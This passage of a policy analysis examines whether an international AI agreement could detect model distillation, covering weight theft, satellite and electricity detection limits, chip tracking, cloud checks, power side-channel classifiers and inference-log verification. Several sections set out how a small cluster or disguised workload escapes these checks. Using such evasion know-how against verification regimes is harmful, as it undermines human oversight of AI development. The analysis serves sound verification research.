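By early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful spy has good reason to keep quiet, and a developer might not notice the theft or might prefer not to announce it. Miller reports that a small group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos in April 2026, but being able to use a model is different from having a copy of it.

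### Is theft worth it for the traces?

Stealing a model's weights to generate distillation data is probably not worthwhile at present. A buyer can get the standard job's traces for about $128,000 from Fable 5.2, or for under $10,000 from an open model. Stealing the weights of a well-protected model would take a skilled team, possibly for months, with a serious risk of exposure. The thief would still have to find the chips and write the software to run the model. The Chinese firms accused of distilling American models allegedly used APIs rather than stolen weights.

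Raoof and colleagues found that a better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. The strongest argument for stealing weights is that they would provide the missing reasoning, but a buyer can get complete reasoning from an open model that is perhaps half a year behind the frontier.

Somebody who has stolen the weights already has the teacher, so the main reason to train a weaker copy would be its smaller size. A student with 70 billion parameters fits on one or two chips, while the stolen model might need dozens, so distillation would let a thief with little hardware use some of the stolen ability widely. It would also hide where that ability came from. A state that had stolen the weights for espionage or cyber operations might generate traces as well, since this would take little extra effort once the difficult part was done.

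Theft would become more attractive if the easier routes closed. Providers could cut a country off from their APIs, as the draft agreement proposes for countries outside it, or detect distillation so well that large jobs rarely finished. That alone wouldn't make theft attractive as long as developers kept releasing strong open models. If open releases stopped as well, the best public teacher would stay at its current level.

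The draft agreement could bring about both conditions. Today, a developer who wants the abilities of a closed model can wait six or seven months for an open one to match them. Once the agreement banned training new frontier models, any closed model that was ahead would stay ahead, and waiting would no longer help. Its weights would become more valuable each year to a country outside the agreement. An agreement that stops new training would therefore also need to require much stronger protection for existing weights, closer to SL5 than to the SL3 that the leading companies have barely reached.

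## How visible a small inference cluster is

When someone runs a teacher model on their own chips, no API provider monitors the prompts. The remaining signs are the purchase of the servers, the space they take up, the electricity they use and the heat they give off.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW per chip including its share of the server. At that rate, two servers with sixteen H100s between them draw about 19 kW, as much as 18 average US homes. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, roughly the output of thirteen electric room heaters, so the room needs about as much air conditioning as a small shop. The two servers fit in one standard rack, or in two if a single rack can't supply enough power. One server with eight H200s needs about half the power and space.

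With good software, the standard job keeps the sixteen chips busy for 9 to 17 days. At the speeds Hugging Face reached in early 2025, it would take three to four and a half months. The faster runs use 4,000 to 8,000 kilowatt-hours, about what an average US home uses in five to ten months. The prompts take up about 0.3 GB and the finished dataset 26 GB. Downloading R1's weights is a far larger transfer, but so many people download them that it is very weak evidence of anything.

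Running a frontier model for two weeks takes a few square metres, while the usual argument for regulating AI through its hardware is based on much larger operations. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power detectable because large-scale development needs big clusters and data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. That is true of training a frontier model.

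### What satellite images can reveal

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) studied how small a computing site must be to escape detection under an international agreement. They concluded that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much harder below that size.

Cooling equipment is the main clue that a building houses a cluster. A 10 MW site can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. Lower-power sites use cooling equipment that many other buildings have.

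| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | A few outdoor condensers | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |
| 16 | 19 kW | One or two ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost anywhere |

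The last row is an estimate for the teacher cluster; the others come from Koopmanschap and Barten. At 100 H100-equivalents, the site fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive external features. The teacher cluster is a sixth of that size and draws about 520 times less power than the smallest site that satellites reliably detect.

The evidence for the 10 MW line is thin, since it comes from a single program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses don't prove much, because a program that recognised half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of larger sites in the test. If there were only ten, a program that misses a quarter of such sites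 would still have about a 6% chance of recognising them all.

They acknowledge that the figure rests on one analysis, which shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers, but the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. With deliberate concealment, they think even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out.

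These doubts matter very little for the teacher cluster, though they matter a lot for a site of 2 or 20 MW. Even the smallest sites that Clymer's program missed had about 26 times the cluster's power. If better methods lowered the detection threshold from 10 MW to 1 MW, the cluster would still be at only one-fiftieth of it.

Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one on a map, because a program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would generate thousands of false leads in the United States alone. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and using documents such as building permits when published images don't reveal the site. Even so, Epoch AI expects to miss some sites far above 10 MW. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that many data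 centres under 100 MW may be too obscure to appear in news reports or databases. It adds that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses the chips inside.

*Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of the research behind *How to Catch a GPU*, concludes that a pause in AI development seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That conclusion doesn't apply to distillation, because running the teacher takes fewer than about 20.

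### Electricity records

A utility company can look for data centres among customers whose power consumption is high and almost constant day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night.

Small data centres are harder to identify by their electricity use, as they are in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Many other customers also have a constant load, such as cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges, smelters and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. A 100 kW computing site wouldn't stand out among the millions of commercial customers in the United States.

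A steady 19 kW load would be very unusual in a family home. In an office block, laboratory or supermarket, it would be a small part of the bill, and the increase would last only a few weeks. Electricity records are therefore more useful for checking a suspected address than for finding one.

Power draw will also become a less useful sign of a small cluster over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the amount of computation chips perform per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for five years, the same computation would take about a tenth of the power, or 2 kW.

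Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the building, so they too can only help confirm that a site already under suspicion houses a cluster. Intercepting internet traffic is not much more promising, because the job's prompts and finished traces amount to less data than many households download in a week.

### Insiders and inspections

People can report a cluster of any size. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work among six ways to check compliance. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but their effect uncertain, because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

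Their report is about projects that use thousands of chips for months. A project of that size has engineers, electricians, managers and suppliers. If each of n people has an independent chance p of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person who knows about a project has a 2% chance of revealing it, a project known to 500 people is almost certain to come out. For a teacher cluster that three people know about, the chance is about 6%. The 2% is only an illustration, and people's decisions aren't really independent, but the calculation shows why a method that works well for large projects may rarely expose a small one.

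An inspector who enters the right room can count the servers, read the chip models off their labels and ask for the logs. The disks may also hold the teacher's weights, the traces it generated and the student model. But inspectors need to know which room to enter, and there are too many offices with an extra air conditioner to visit them all.

They would also need a legal reason to go there. Under the rule that MIRI restates in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), only clusters of more than sixteen H100s have to register, so a cluster of exactly sixteen could be visible without breaking it.

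### Tracking chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments should focus on tracking AI chips rather than searching for secret data centres. They think a state that had 5,000 chips could hide a cluster of that size. They also point out that AI accounts for less than a fifth of data-centre power, so inspectors who started by searching data centres would spend most of their time in ones without AI chips.

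Chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only three firms make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An agreement could require each chip to be recorded at the factory and tracked through testing, packaging and sale to a known address. This works as well for sixteen chips as for 16,000, although a small number is easier to steal or divert on the way.

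*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) considers developers who spread a training run over many small clusters. It recommends countering them with whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on the memory and computing power of each cluster. These measures also suit a teacher cluster, since none depends on spotting a building from above. Sixteen H100s cost enough that the purchase should appear in a company's accounts.

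Sales records name the first buyer but may miss a resale or a move. Inspectors could visit the registered address, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart also describe a remote method, in which a chip answers signals from servers in several parts of the world and signs each answer with a secret key. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the response time sets a limit on the distance:

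maximum distance = 200 km × response time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a server in Frankfurt within 4 milliseconds must be within about 400 km of it. Using several servers narrows the possible area to where their ranges overlap. The method can show that a chip has left the country, but not whether it is in the same room as fifteen others. It also fails if somebody extracts the secret key, so Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

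The big gap in tracking is the chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has identified hold only 15% of the total. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

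*How to Catch a GPU* uses that number as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. The problem looks much worse for small clusters, because a million chips are enough for 62,500 clusters of sixteen. Most of the chips probably belong to ordinary companies and universities that nobody has asked about them. But a registry started today would have to find them one owner at a time, and it would still leave out gaming cards and ordinary processors, which the paper does not cover.

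Scher and Thiergart recommended in 2024 that governments start early, for example by tracking resales of H100s through 2025. They also suggested tax incentives or other support for universities and start-ups that move their chips into large data centres. The untracked chips will matter less as they wear out and as teacher models become too large to run on them. Kimi K3 is already too large for sixteen H100s, but R1 can run on them for as long as the chips work.

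### Rented chips

If the cluster is rented, the cloud company knows the customer's name, payment method, number of chips and hours of use. It can also measure how much power its servers draw and how much data goes in and out. It usually can't read the prompts or tell which model is running, because the customer controls the software on the rented machines and expects privacy.

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a paper from the British research organisation GovAI, recommends identity checks for cloud customers whose use exceeds a certain level. It argues that the amount of computing a customer uses can indicate a project's scale and potential risk, and that a cloud company can stop the service later, whereas a seller loses control of a chip once it ships.

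Whether such a check would cover the standard job depends on the threshold. The job takes 3,300 to 6,600 GPU-hours on H100s, enough for 1.2 to 2.3 × 10²² operations at full 16-bit speed. Executive Order 14110, a former US rule, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at least 4,000 times as many, so a check with that threshold would not catch this customer.

A threshold of 10²² operations would cover the standard job if it counted the capacity a customer rents, but not if it counted the operations the chips perform, because decode leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Rented capacity is also easier for the provider to measure. But a threshold that low on rented capacity would cover anybody who rents two ordinary servers for a couple of weeks, including many university groups, and the check would identify customers without showing what they use the servers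 for.

A cloud company could learn more without reading its customers' text. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected mode that hides data from the machine's owner and can issue a signed statement about what software is running. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes using this to confirm that a particular model wrote a particular output. It rates the method as near-term and estimates that companies could comply with a requirement to use it within two or three years. Several cloud companies offer the hardware, but the main commercial model APIs don't yet offer the feature. The signed statement could show that R1 was running, but not what the customer wanted the text for.

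Rented chips normally sit in a large data centre, which the draft agreement would require its owner to declare. Inspectors could then put their own instruments next to the chips, which they can't do with a cluster that nobody has found.

### Measuring power inside declared sites

Power measurements can distinguish training from inference because the chip's power draw follows a different pattern in each. A training step has a forward pass through the model, a backward pass that works out how to change the parameters, and an update that changes them. Inference has only the forward pass. During the update, the chip spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so its power draw drops briefly.

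Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 open language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier then sorted the samples into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen. When they disguised the training in four ways, an improved classifier detected at least 99% of three kinds and 48% to 88% of the fourth. An extra rule raised detection of the fourth kind to at least 98%.

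The probe has to be at the chip, and the models had 4 to 21 billion parameters, so nobody knows how well this would work on sixteen chips running R1. A meter on a whole building would be much easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) tests a method for such a meter. When many chips train one model, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall in the same cycle. The method looks for this cycle and follows it as it speeds up or slows down.

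The detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute recordings. Against the most effective disguise tested, it caught 87% of runs within a day. But all the recordings were simulated, and the inference part of the simulation is the paper's own model, which has not been compared with measurements from a real facility.

They also warn that inference on large batches of stored questions could have a cycle similar to that of training. Trace generation is that kind of work, so the method might mistake it for training from a building's meter readings. This seems unlikely for R1 on sixteen H100s. At 8,600 tokens per second and about a thousand traces at once, the cluster completes eight or nine steps per second, while the method searches for cycles between 0.3 and 1.7 per second. At a large site with 10,000 chips, the other chips would also hide the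 cluster's signal, since sixteen chips are only 0.16% of the total.

These methods would most likely classify trace generation correctly as inference. This would help an inspector looking for training, but not one looking for distillation.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, describes a method that might help more. It checks whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared, rather than whether it is training. Inspectors first record the chip's current during the declared work, and a program later flags any current that looks different. Kimpson tested this on one H200 with a very small language model. The program detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It needed no examples of training, but it can miss violations without any warning if the first recording isn't honest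 and complete.

When Kimpson left prefill out of the first recording, the program flagged every sample of prefill as unfamiliar, so the current evidently differs between reading prompts and writing replies. DeepSeek's customers sent more text than they received, whereas the standard job has hardly any prompt text. If a site declared an ordinary chat service and then ran the standard job, the near absence of prefill might be detectable. Nobody has tested this, and an honest service that answers short maths questions would have the same pattern.

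The subject of the generated text probably has no visible effect on a cluster's power record. Scher and Thiergart expect a model that answers questions about sport to look almost the same as one that answers questions about cybersecurity. If so, a teacher model writing 800,000 maths solutions for a student model should have the same power record as a homework service writing them for 800,000 pupils.

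Power is also a poor measure of how much work a site has done. The total energy is

energy = declared operations × energy for each + hidden operations × energy for each + overhead

A power meter measures only power, and the energy per operation varies with the numbers being processed and the number format the chip uses. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from A100s to calculate how much hidden computation could be consistent with a power record. In the worst case, it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, which is possible because hidden work can use a faster number format. With the tightest extra restrictions, including a rerun of the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%. At a site with 1,000 chips, that equals the full capacity of 59 chips, so the work of sixteen chips could go unnoticed.

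### What could identify trace generation

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expects that checking only total training computation, or the split between training and inference, will not be enough. To recognise distillation, an inspector needs to know what the model wrote and what happened to the text.

The most direct evidence would be a log of prompts and replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes recording every input and output along with the model version, the software version and the random seed, which determines the model's random choices. A separate, trusted server then reruns a random sample of the prompts. If the results differ, either the log is wrong or a different model produced the text.

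The sample can be small. Suppose that a fraction p of the entries is false and the inspector repeats k of them. The chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1% of the log's entries are false, repeating 300 randomly chosen entries gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry, whether the log has 800,000 entries or 800 million. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) calculates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, running continuously, could check even a very large service this way. It also describes how to reproduce a model's output exactly, which is difficult because computers round numbers differently when they add them in a different order.

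A log can be accurate but incomplete. To detect omissions, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamp and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) for all data that enters or leaves a data centre. Inspectors can later ask the operator to show that the declared work accounts for that traffic. The content stays private unless there is a dispute. The method applies only to sites that inspectors already know about, so finding undeclared chips requires other methods.

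Even with a complete and accurate log, a person or program must still recognise the distillation job in it. The signs in the text are much the same as those API providers look for. An inspector at the site can also check where the text went, since a chat service sends each reply to a user within seconds, while a distiller stores the replies for training. If that training happens at the same site, power measurements could reveal it, and its timing would link the student model to the stored replies.

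Reading the logs of a shared data centre would expose the private questions of many people who have nothing to do with distillation. An agreement could limit this by letting a program examine the logs inside the building and report only suspicious patterns. The agreement would still need to define which patterns are suspicious, since companies also generate large amounts of text to test their products or translate documents.

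Repeating the work requires the model's weights, as *DiFR* (2025) notes of its own methods for checking outputs. Any inspector can download the weights for R1. For a stolen model, the inspector would need help from the developer it was stolen from. That developer has a strong reason to cooperate, and could test whether its model was likely to have written the traces found on the thief's disks.
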